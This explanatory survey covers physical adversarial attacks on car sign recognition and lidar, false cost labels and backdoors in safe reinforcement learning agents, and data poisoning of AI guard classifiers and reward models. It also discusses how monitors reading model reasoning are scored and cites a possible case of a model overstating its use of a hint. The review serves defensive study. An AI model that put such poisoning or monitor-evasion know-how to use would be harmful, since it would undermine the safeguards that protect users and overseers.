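*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. It was unclear how many other cars the attack would work on.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to keep a camera from recognising a sign, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against publicly available recognition models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

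Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked every time, and both kept the same car from detecting the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic models.

The success rates reported in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work on the four cars. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, fooled none of them, while the two that succeeded had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. A low success rate in the laboratory therefore does not prove that a particular car is safe.

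One reason for the failures may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. A sign they saw for as little as one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and was cleared only when the car passed the sign's position. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car must therefore succeed every time the camera could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

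Suppose there are n such moments and the attack has an independent chance p of working at each. Then

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ,

chance of creating a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it succeeds about 3% of the time at hiding a real sign and about 97% of the time at creating a fake one. Earlier papers roughly averaged the success rate over the moments, which would give 50% for both attacks. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in tests on academic models, one published method succeeded 12% of the time at hiding signs and 64% at creating them.

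However, memory can't explain all of the results. The only car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Differences between the companies' recognition models probably matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect those models.

In these tests, an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to its driver. The driver could still see the real sign, so a successful attack would not necessarily cause an accident. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, although the cars' memory of signs should make those attacks easier. A car moving at 5 mph has many chances to recognise a sign, so attacks that hide signs might work more often at normal speeds.

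### When a small error is enough

Tests on a real street suggest that attacks that fool a detector only occasionally still matter, despite tracking and memory. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance, such as fog, glare and random noise, to recorded camera and lidar data. They then applied the ones that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a full-size car driving itself at 20 km/h.

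The effect on the detector often did not predict the effect on the car. Randomly removing lidar points reduced the detector's usual detections by about a quarter on average, but the car completed its route even at the strongest setting. Adding one type of noise reduced them by only about 6%, yet one run ended in what the researchers classed as a collision after a tenth of the route. The camera-based driving system was just as unpredictable. It completed the route with strong simulated raindrops on the lens, but failed near the end with a filter that had barely changed its steering on recorded data.

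Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that nearby vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the lidar system's detections, and suggest that these gaps could be long enough to cause a collision. In the Apollo simulation, however, the car apparently coped with short gaps. The two systems used different software, and the outcome may depend largely on how long each one keeps tracking an object it no longer detects. Tracking for longer protects against hidden obstacles but could also make a car keep braking for a phantom object.

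These disturbances were not attacks, so the tests may understate the danger. They still show that a low detector error rate is not enough to call a car safe.

Using several types of sensor can help, because a camera or radar may still detect a pedestrian the lidar has missed. The benefit depends on how the car combines their data, known as sensor fusion. If any one sensor can trigger braking, hiding an object from the lidar alone achieves little, but a fake obstacle in any sensor can stop the car. If the sensors have to agree, fake obstacles are harder to create, but real ones are easier to hide.

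Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider sensor fusion helpful but far from sufficient, because self-driving cars rely heavily on lidar and researchers have also found weaknesses in cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe attacks on fusion itself as an emerging threat, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list its fragility among the field's overlooked problems. Neither lidar study tested a commercial robotaxi, so they cannot show how much fusion would protect one.

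### Attacks on moving vehicles

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that lidar spoofing is difficult to sustain against a moving target because it requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor. But a faster car also has less time to respond to an attack. In simulations of a visual attack on cameras, *PHANTOM* (2025) found that a car at 50 mph had only 0.18 seconds to respond, in which it would travel about four metres. The paper warns that emergency braking could then cause a rear-end collision. A simulation cannot show whether a production car would brake hard for something it had detected so briefly.

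Sato, Suzuki and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a lidar attack can work on a car moving at speed. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while roadside equipment was used to try to hide the pedestrian from the lidar. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres away, so ordinary misses cannot explain the result.

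A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If a pedestrian in its path became visible 20 metres ahead and the system took half a second to respond, the car would travel eight metres before it began to brake. It would still be moving at about 39 km/h when it reached the pedestrian.

The researchers also developed an attack on lidars that use pulse fingerprinting. The attack requires some knowledge of how the target lidar scans. In an outdoor test, it hid a car from a lidar 12 metres away, the same fingerprinting model that had prevented every collision in the earlier simulation. It succeeded 98% of the time over 15 seconds, so a sensor that withstands current attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

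The new attack's results were less convincing against a different fingerprinting lidar on a moving car. At 60 km/h and more than 50 metres from the pedestrian, the attack succeeded every time, and the detector always found the pedestrian without it. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. But at that distance the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the attack may have made no difference.

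None of these high-speed runs tested a car that was driving itself. To test one, the researchers used a vehicle with an older lidar, controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, a phantom wall appeared while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed still while the attack lasted.

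The researchers think similar crashes are very likely at higher speeds. This inference is reasonable for a vehicle that depends on one vulnerable lidar, but less certain for a commercial self-driving car with other sensors and private safeguards. The road was also straight and flat, and the researchers knew the lidar's height in advance.

The hiding attacks leave an unusual random pattern in the point cloud, so a car might detect the attack and slow down even if it could not detect the pedestrian. Recovering the missing scene is much harder. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the corrupted point cloud is close to random noise and retains no structure from which to reconstruct the original objects.

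### Attacks on public roads

None of these studies reports a malicious attack on a car's sensors on a public road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues saw no major technical obstacle to such an attack, but their equipment is expensive, and someone who only wants to cause a crash has cheaper ways to do it. They suggest that an attacker might instead want to damage the reputation of self-driving services. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

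As with factories, the absence of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, especially since a lidar can work normally again as soon as the interference stops. Attacks that alter a physical object are easier to discover afterwards. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes one that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026, in which tape stuck over the sensor distorts what a lidar or camera detects. The attacker has to touch the car but does not have to aim at a moving target, and anyone who inspects the sensor can find the tape.

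## What does an agent learn when its cost labels are wrong?

An agent trained on cost labels that are too low learns to take more risk than its cost limit allows, while its recorded costs stay within the limit. Removing tape from a car's lidar restores its view, but this agent stays unsafe after the false labels stop, until someone retrains it or otherwise removes what it learned.

### How cost labels restrain an agent

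*Safety Modulation* (2025) uses a simple version of safe reinforcement learning in which each step that breaks a safety rule has a cost of 1, and the total cost must stay within the limit κ.

A label describes only one step, but the agent also has to avoid actions that lead to trouble later. It therefore trains a cost critic, a model that predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. *CSPO* (2026) gives the standard definition:

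Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c₀ is the cost of the first step, c₁ the cost of the next, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1.

As in Q-learning, the critic learns from each step's label plus its own discounted prediction for the next step, so a cost at one step also raises the predictions for earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, a crash ten steps ahead adds about 0.90 to the predicted cost. If someone changes the crash's label from 1 to 0, the critic underestimates the danger of the crash and of every step leading up to it.

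The agent also needs something that makes it give up reward when the predicted cost is too high. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use a common method that adds a multiplier λ to the objective:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ).

Training adjusts the policy π to maximize this. It also raises λ while the cost is above κ and lowers it, possibly to zero, while the cost is below κ. A high λ means the agent needs a large reward to justify each unit of cost.

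Another method is a gate. CPQ, one of the algorithms that Jiang and colleagues tested, counts an action's reward only if the action's predicted cost is at most κ. When an agent learns from recordings, both the multiplier and the gate depend on costs computed from the labels, so neither can correct a wrong label.

### A small example

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The risky action earns more reward but costs 1, the safe action costs 0, and κ = 0.1. With correct labels, the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

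Now suppose that a share q of the risky steps in the training data has a recorded cost of 0. The average label for the risky action is then 1 − q, so an agent that takes it with probability p expects a cost of p(1 − q). To stay within the limit, it can choose

p = min(1, κ/(1 − q)).

Every risky action really costs 1, so p is also the true expected cost.

| Share of risky steps recorded as costless | Cost the agent expects | True cost |
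|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Mislabelling half of the risky steps only doubles the true cost, but mislabelling nine tenths of them removes the restraint altogether. The expected cost is the same in every row, so an engineer who checked only that figure would not notice the difference.

In this example, a gate blocks the risky action completely while the average label is above 0.1 and permits it completely once q reaches 0.9. It therefore withstands moderate mislabelling better than a multiplier, but it fails without warning.

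False steps can make up 0.9 of the risky steps while being a small part of the whole dataset, because dangerous steps are often rare in recordings of safe behaviour. Suppose 1% of the genuine steps are risky and correctly labelled, and an attacker adds risky steps with a cost of 0 until they make up 5% of the data. In 10,000 steps, 500 would be false risky steps and only 95 would be genuine ones, so q would be about 0.84 and the true cost about 0.63, six times the limit. If the false steps made up 15% of the data, the agent would always take the risky action.

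Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If a share s of the safe steps has a recorded cost of 1, the permitted probability of the risky action falls to (κ − s)/(1 − s), which can make the agent too cautious to be useful. The permitted probability reaches zero when s is 0.1, and beyond that no policy appears to meet the limit.

### How far false costs can move a policy

Huang and Zhu calculated how much false costs can change what an agent learns. Their agent minimises a single cost and has no separate reward or limit, so their results apply more directly to a cost critic than to a complete safe agent.

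If no cost label is wrong by more than ε, they proved, no learned value is wrong by more than

ε/(1 − β),

where β is the discount factor. For β = 0.8, errors can grow fivefold, and for β = 0.99 a hundredfold. In a later chapter, Huang and Zhu call this result "No Butterfly Effect", because a tiny falsification cannot cause a huge change in the learned values. They also proved a similar bound for an algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of one fixed policy, which is what a cost critic does.

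The action an agent chooses can still change abruptly, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two actions with almost the same value. In Huang and Zhu's setting, this does little harm, because their bound implies that the policy's true cost is at most 2ε/(1 − β) above the minimum.

A designer could use the bound to set a stricter limit. If β is 0.99 and no label is wrong by more than 0.05, the predicted cost is wrong by at most 5, so an agent with a true limit of 10 could train with a limit of 5. This works when labels are slightly inaccurate, but not when an attacker changes a label from 1 to 0. The bound on the error is then 100, which is the highest possible total discounted cost when each step costs at most 1.

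Huang and Zhu also calculated the minimum falsification a particular attack would need. In their example, an agent controls a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that releases water through a turbine. With true costs, the agent learns to open the valve at the high and medium levels and shut it at the low one. The attacker wants the agent to keep the valve shut at the high level, so that the reservoir overflows.

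At the high level, the learned long-run cost is 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it, where negative costs represent profit from electricity. To reverse their order, an attacker must change at least one of these long-run costs by at least half the difference, or 17.66. Because the discount factor is 0.8, a change in the per-step costs changes the long-run costs by at most five times as much. The attack is therefore impossible if every false per-step cost is within 17.66/5, or about 3.53, of the true one.

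A falsification smaller than this figure must fail, but a larger one may fail too. For example, by the paper's equations, an attacker who could change only the cost of shutting the valve at the high level would succeed only by reducing it from 30 to below about −5.3.

An attacker who can set every cost can teach the agent any policy, but sometimes control of a few costs is enough. False costs at the high level alone could teach the reservoir agent to shut the valve at that level and open it at both lower levels, whatever the true costs there. An engineer who noticed the wrong behaviour at the low level and checked only that level's labels would find no errors.

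*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete answer for rewards in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features of each state and action. It provides a test for whether an attacker can make a chosen policy look best without changing the rewards that policy receives.

In some problems, the attacker has to falsify rewards only when the agent departs from the policy the attacker wants it to learn, which happens less often as training continues. Other problems are hard to poison because of their structure. In these, the total falsification must grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard algorithm with no special defence. This result does not cover problems with a separate cost limit, so we cannot use it to identify which safe reinforcement learning problems have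 this protection.

### False observations after training

An agent trained on correct labels can still exceed its limit if its observations are false after deployment. Liu and colleagues studied this in tasks they call "tempting", where some policy that breaks the limit earns more reward than any policy that respects it.

The optimal policy in such a task provably has an expected cost of exactly κ. If its expected cost were lower, it could earn more reward by occasionally following the tempting policy. In the small example, the optimal agent takes the risky action exactly 10% of the time, so a false observation that raises this to 11% breaks the limit.

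Liu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the extra cost. The bound grows with the size of the false change and with how sharply the policy responds to changes in its observations, but it is very cautious. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step costs at most 1, and the falsification shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most 0.1%. The bound still allows about 28 units of extra cost, when the most an agent could incur in total is 100.

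Small false changes had large effects in the experiments. A simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred costs for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Under the strongest attacks, its average cost rose from 0.16 to 184, and its reward also rose from 561 to 625. An older type of attack, designed to reduce an agent's reward, often failed to raise the cost because it kept the agent away from risky situations.

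The trained agents had costs near zero before the attack, so the theorem about optimal policies does not fully explain these results. A likelier explanation is that the agents stayed close to dangerous states without entering them. For example, a car that gets more reward for going faster has an incentive to drive just below the speed limit, where it incurs no cost but has little margin for error.

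More recent experiments support this explanation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks made without access to the policies' internal workings. At the largest falsification tested, the average cost of a standard car policy rose to 257, while policies that drove more slowly had costs of 29 to 68. The slower policies had no costs at the two smaller levels of falsification.

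Across five simulated tasks, Fan and colleagues raised average costs from at most 1.14 to between 12 and 257. In one driving task, the reward stayed within 4% of normal, so an operator who monitored only performance would probably have missed the attack. In tests on an indoor track, a small wheeled robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs and in none of 20 ordinary runs. Random errors with the same maximum size caused no exits in five runs. The attack changed data inside the robot's perception software, so the test does not show that someone could get the same result by manipulating the camera's input from outside.

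Training on attacked observations can help. In Liu and colleagues' car task, it kept the average cost at or below 0.04 under the strongest attacks, but reduced normal reward by about a tenth. Fan and colleagues tested such policies with larger falsifications and found the protection inconsistent. On one drone task, two of these policies had average costs of 108 and 210, compared with 66 for a policy with no defence. Another method penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. Its best version cut the cost on that task to zero, but the policy earned only about half the normal reward.

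*TCRL* (2026) extends this kind of training to disturbances that are correlated over time. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted attacks to several defences that had worked in experiments, and looks for mathematical guarantees instead.

Backdoors, described earlier, can also make an agent exceed its limit. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) implanted them in agents with a cost limit of 25. One agent's cost averaged 22.9 normally and 55.2 when the trigger pattern appeared. In 40 of 45 settings, the agent kept to the limit without the pattern, exceeded it with the pattern and earned at least as much reward. These attacks did not use false cost labels, so checking the labels would not expose them.

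### Repairing a poisoned agent

The obvious way to repair an agent that has learned from false labels is to delete the false data and retrain. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed Safe-RULE, a faster method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. It tries to make the existing agent "unlearn" the false data.

Safe-RULE continues to train the agent's reward and cost critics normally on the clean recordings. For actions in the false recordings, it lowers the predicted reward and pushes the predicted cost toward a target slightly above the limit κ (10.5 when κ is 10). It then updates the policy with the corrected critics. It gives the false recordings more weight until the policy's predicted cost on them reaches the target, and less weight afterwards.

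One part of this design is hard to justify. In situations from the false recordings, the update steers the policy towards actions with a high predicted cost. Jiang and colleagues say that this moves the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, but the corrected critic assigns high costs to the poisoned actions. They did not test this step separately.

The experiments used four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. False recordings made up 5% or 15% of the data and showed one of three kinds of behaviour: high cost, high reward without regard for cost, or low reward. All were labelled as having zero cost. The table shows the average cost before and after the repair on one task, CarCircle, when the false recordings showed high-cost behaviour. The cost limit was 10.

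| Algorithm | 5% false data | 15% false data |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 88.8 → 10.2 | 136.2 → 34.4 |
| CPQ | 52.4 → 0.0 | 195.9 → 0.7 |
| BEAR-Lag | 64.6 → 3.9 | 94.1 → 2.9 |
| COptiDICE | 94.1 → 38.3 | 90.7 → 10.6 |

All eight costs fell substantially, but four remained above the limit. The paper is inconsistent about the first of these four, because two other tables imply a repaired cost of 7.6, which would be within the limit, instead of 10.2.

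After Safe-RULE's repair, the cost fell in 80 of the 96 combinations of task, algorithm, behaviour and amount of false data, stayed the same in five and rose in 11. Before the repair, 77 of the poisoned agents exceeded the cost limit, and 31 of them still did afterwards.

All 11 agents whose cost rose stayed within the limit, which makes the increases less worrying. In ten cases, the reward also rose, often because the poisoned agent had been failing at its task. For instance, CPQ's poisoned agents on AntVelocity had no cost but a reward of about −3,000. After the repair, their rewards rose to roughly 930 to 1,970, and most had a small cost. Only BCQ-Lag on AntVelocity with 15% low-reward recordings got worse on both measures, as its cost rose from 5.1 to 6.8 and its reward fell from 2,678 to 2,135.

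The repair reduced the reward in 35 of the 96 cases. Some loss is expected, because an agent that ignores its limit can earn more reward, but the loss was sometimes large. With 15% high-cost recordings, BCQ-Lag's reward on AntVelocity fell from 2,898 to 1,801, and its cost was still 10.1.

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on the clean data alone. They present this baseline in charts and describe the repaired agents as slightly worse than these agents, at least for the high-cost recordings. The comparison is inexact because the clean agents trained for ten million steps and the poisoned ones for one million.

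An older unlearning method, Trajdeleter, sometimes reduced cost more than Safe-RULE did. It was designed for agents without cost limits, but Jiang and colleagues adapted it to include costs. On CarCircle, the adapted version reduced BCQ-Lag's cost to 1.7 with 5% high-cost recordings and to 25.8 with 15%. Both costs were lower than with Safe-RULE, though the rewards were lower too.

Another comparison raises doubts about why the method works. If the false labels harm the agent through the critics, correcting the critics should make it safer. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 5% high-cost recordings by updating the policy but not the poisoned critics. Of 16 agents, seven had a lower cost when the critics were also corrected, eight had a higher cost, and one showed no difference. Reward improved more often, in ten cases.

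Safe-RULE's clearest advantage is speed. For CPQ on CarCircle, it took about nine minutes, while retraining took 276. But retraining is the safer choice for a system that could hurt someone if the false data are known and retraining takes less than five hours. Unlearning would be more valuable for an agent that takes weeks to train. All the tests were simulations, so Safe-RULE's effect on a physical robot is still unknown.

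### When some false labels remain

Safe-RULE starts from a complete list of the false recordings. An incomplete list would undermine even retraining, because false data that nobody has identified can put the fault back into the new model (*Potion*, Schoepf and Foster, 2024).

In the small example, suppose 90 of 100 risky steps are falsely labeled with a cost of 0, so the agent always takes the risky action. If an investigator finds and deletes half of the mislabeled steps, 45 remain, along with the 10 correctly labeled ones. The average label is then 10/55, or about 0.18, and the retrained agent takes the risky action 55% of the time. Even deleting 81 of the 90 would leave the true cost at 0.19, almost twice the limit.

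A complete list of the poisoned data does not guarantee a good repair either. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers whose owners had identified all of it. The results varied widely with the type and amount of poison. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 false examples but not with 5,000.

An alternative is to design the learner to tolerate some false labels without knowing which ones are false. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that receives one yes-or-no label for each run. An adversary can reverse some of the labels, and the learner knows only the maximum number that can be reversed.

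This removes the need for a list but makes the agent more cautious. In the small example, the learner might be given an upper bound of 50 false labels in the data. If it has 100 recordings of the safe action, all labelled 0, it cannot rule out an average cost of 0.5, five times the limit. It would need at least 500 such recordings to establish that the safe action is within the limit.

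## Can the classifiers that guard AI models be corrupted?

Researchers have corrupted guard classifiers in laboratory tests by getting false examples into the data used to update them. It is unclear whether anyone has done this to a guard in public use. The corruption lasts until the developer retrains the guard, as it does in an agent trained on false cost labels.

A corrupted classifier does the most harm when the model behind it would not refuse a dangerous request by itself. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, describes such a model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biology classifiers switched off, an early variant of OpenAI's model rarely refused the requests in one test. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them, so the classifiers were apparently blocking most of these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem,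 OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

### How developers build a guard and keep it current

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written rules. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

Developers also have to respond to jailbreaks that appear after release. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied one way of doing this, called rapid response. They report that it is part of Anthropic's production safeguards. The developer collects new jailbreaks that got past the guard, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the guard on the results. The guard can then learn to recognise a whole family of attacks from a few observed cases.

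| Stage | What goes into it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Rules about permitted and prohibited content | The developer's staff |
| Examples and labels | Text from language models, people or public collections | Staff, labellers, and whoever wrote the text or built the model that generated it |
| Training | The examples and an existing model to start from | Staff and the supplier of that model |
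| Threshold | A sample of ordinary conversations | Staff and, slightly, the users in the sample |
| Updates | Newly observed misuse | Outsiders, including attackers |

A classifier is most exposed to corruption when it is updated, because updates draw on new jailbreaks written by the people it is supposed to stop. A developer can keep strangers away from the written policy, but has to look at what they send to learn about new misuse.

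OpenAI has released a guard model that needs fewer examples. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, describes the model, which reads a written policy each time it judges content. A developer can move the boundary by editing the policy, which gives outsiders no training data to corrupt. Someone could still have poisoned the model's original training.

This design has costs. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, and that its model can be slow and use a lot of computing power. On two public tests, the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

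F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If precision and recall were both 80%, one flag in five would be wrong and the model would miss one harmful item in five. Developers who want very few false refusals therefore still have a reason to train a dedicated guard, even though training gives attackers a chance to corrupt it.

### Error rates and costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for this kind of guard. The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, including the three described earlier. The production design adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier.

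| Design | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Single classifier that sees inputs and outputs together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage design | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production design with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The production figure comes from running the guard in the background on a month of real traffic. It includes every request the guard would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so false refusals were at most one request in 2,000. The count is unusually reliable because it needs no labels.

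The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. The table gives a fairer comparison, because the older pair of classifiers, as rebuilt for these tests, refused only 0.073% of traffic. By that measure, refusals fell by just under a third. Computation fell by much more. The production design refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

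The evidence that the production design is harder to beat is also weaker than it looks in the table. If the production design had the same vulnerability rate as the older pair, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testing programmes also changed between designs.

### When the labels are wrong or disputed

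Most error rates depend on labels. Suppose 10,000 test requests are labeled "harmless", but 100 of them are harmful. A perfect guard would block those 100 and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, twenty times the production figure above. Even without an attacker, engineers who loosened the guard to remove these apparent errors would cause it to miss harmful requests.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that scores dropped sharply on two groups of tests. In one group, the model's reasoning often mentioned a hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. A separate grader checked only the final answer, found no bias from the hint, and counted the flag as a false alarm. Both judgements were defensible, because the monitor assessed whether the model used the hint in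 its reasoning, while the grader assessed whether the hint biased the answer.

OpenAI concluded that much of the drop probably came from this kind of mismatch, but it could not rule out that the model sometimes overstated its use of the hint. It removed both groups from future reports until it could fix them. A developer who trusted the scores might have spent months trying to fix a monitor that already worked.

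Human labellers can disagree for similar reasons. One may judge a chemistry question by its wording and another by what a malicious person could do with the answer. If the policy does not specify which criterion to use, there is no correct label to restore, and the counterfactual test used throughout this subject has no clear result. Averaging the votes records the disagreement without settling which criterion applies.

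A label can also be right for a whole conversation but wrong for parts of it. Cunningham and colleagues had one label for each exchange, but their probe had to give a score after every word fragment. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. They therefore gave more weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, so that it could give the harmless opening a low score without being penalised.

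Corrupted preferences are a related danger for reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare two answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If people choose a safe answer over an unsafe one 90% of the time, the model learns a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the safe one. If someone reverses a fifth of those comparisons, the safe answer wins only 74% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.0. When half are reversed, the gap disappears.

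Scattered mistakes weaken a preference long before they reverse it. Corruption confined to one subject is more dangerous, because it can reverse the preference on that subject while barely changing the dataset as a whole. It is also hard to recognise from the votes alone, since a 74% majority could equally come from honest disagreement. Unlike a corrupted guard, a corrupted reward model changes the chatbot's own policy, so correcting the reward model afterwards does not help until the developer also retrains the chatbot.

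### What poisoned updates can do

Huang and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the data used to update an open guard model could make it wrongly flag up to 100% of targeted harmless requests and miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

Both figures are maximums. When the targets were requests about particular academic subjects, the false alarm rate ranged from 47% to 98% across five subjects. The guard was Meta's Llama Guard 4, and each update used about 6,000 training examples, half of them harmless. A commercial developer may use far more data, mix old examples with new ones and run other checks, so we can't tell from these percentages how a particular company's guard would respond. Still, a small share of bad data can be enough to corrupt a guard, as it was for the agents trained on false cost labels.

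An attacker whose bad data caused only false alarms could also make the classifier miss more dangers, if the developer didn't find the data and raised the classifier's threshold to reduce refusals.

These laboratory tests do not show that anyone has poisoned a deployed guard. Before publishing, Huang and colleagues told the developers they thought might be directly affected and received approval to release the work, which suggests they took the risk to real products seriously. A real attack might not become public, because it might affect few requests, and a developer who found bad data could remove it without telling anyone.

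### Cleaning the data and vetting updates

The simplest precaution is to inspect new examples before training on them. Huang and colleagues used a language model as an inspector. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned examples overall and 24.1% of the hardest type, and it wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. If the poisoned examples that got through were as harmful as the rest, an attacker would have to submit about ten times as many to have the same effect. Inspection is therefore useful, but it would not stop someone who can easily submit that many.

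Repairing the suspicious examples worked less well than rejecting them. Of the cases the inspector caught, the repair deleted everything in 35% and left traces of the manipulation in 56%. A developer with plenty of other examples would do better to reject the suspicious ones.

Replacing the model that writes the variations with one trained to resist manipulation was more effective, cutting false alarms on one targeted subject from 98% to zero. However, the attack was fixed in advance, and the researchers expect an attack designed against this defence to do better. The result also covers only false alarms on that subject, so it is not evidence about missed dangers.

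Another approach is to rewrite all the training text, whether or not it looks suspicious. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) take each training example and find similar texts in a collection known to be harmless. They give the example and the similar texts to a language model, which writes a safe version of the example. Training then uses only the rewritten text. The rewriting model does not have to identify the poisoned examples, as long as it avoids reproducing whatever made them harmful.

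The tests covered four chat models and five kinds of backdoor. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence and 30.7% with rewriting. When the rewriting was done without the harmless texts for reference, they succeeded 40.2% of the time. With the best of the older defences, they succeeded 49.0% of the time. In a timing test, that older defence made the whole process take about seven times as long, while rewriting made it take 38.5% longer. Rewriting is clearly the better defence, but a backdoor that still works almost a third of the time is a serious problem.

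The experiments used only chat models, so it is also unclear how well the method would transfer to guards. Unlike a chat model, which can learn from harmless text alone, a guard needs harmful examples to learn where the boundary is. If a developer rewrote a harmful example to be harmless but kept its "harmful" label, the guard would learn to raise false alarms. Rewriting could still clean the harmless examples in a guard's data, or rephrase harmful ones without changing their meaning, but those uses need their own tests.

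Developers can also test the updated guard before releasing it, but they need to check refusal rates for individual subjects as well as the overall rate. Suppose a guard normally refuses 50 of every 100,000 conversations, and an update makes it refuse every conversation on a subject that accounts for one in 10,000. The total would rise from 50 to about 60, which could be hard to notice because a count of 50 often varies by seven or more through chance alone. Checking that subject separately would show refusals rising from almost none to all ten conversations.

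Checking the guard by subject works only for the subjects someone thought to include. It is even less effective against a backdoor, because the guard behaves normally until an input contains the hidden pattern, and there are theoretical limits on finding backdoors in a finished model. Developers can also keep the previous version of the guard, which takes little effort. If users report strange refusals, the developer can run the same requests through both versions and return to the old one while investigating.

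### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most guards read text. A probe instead reads activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each word fragment. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high z means the probe considers the content harmful. Because the protected model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no cost.

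Probes also tend to make different mistakes from guards that read text. The production design of Cunningham and colleagues uses this by combining the two scores for any exchange that the probe passes on:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

A combination like this might give some protection against poisoning, because corrupting one part would not fully determine the result. The protection would be much weaker if both parts learned from the same bad data. In this system, the probe's training examples came from the same collection, and a larger guard classifier labeled them. An error in that classifier could spread to the probe.

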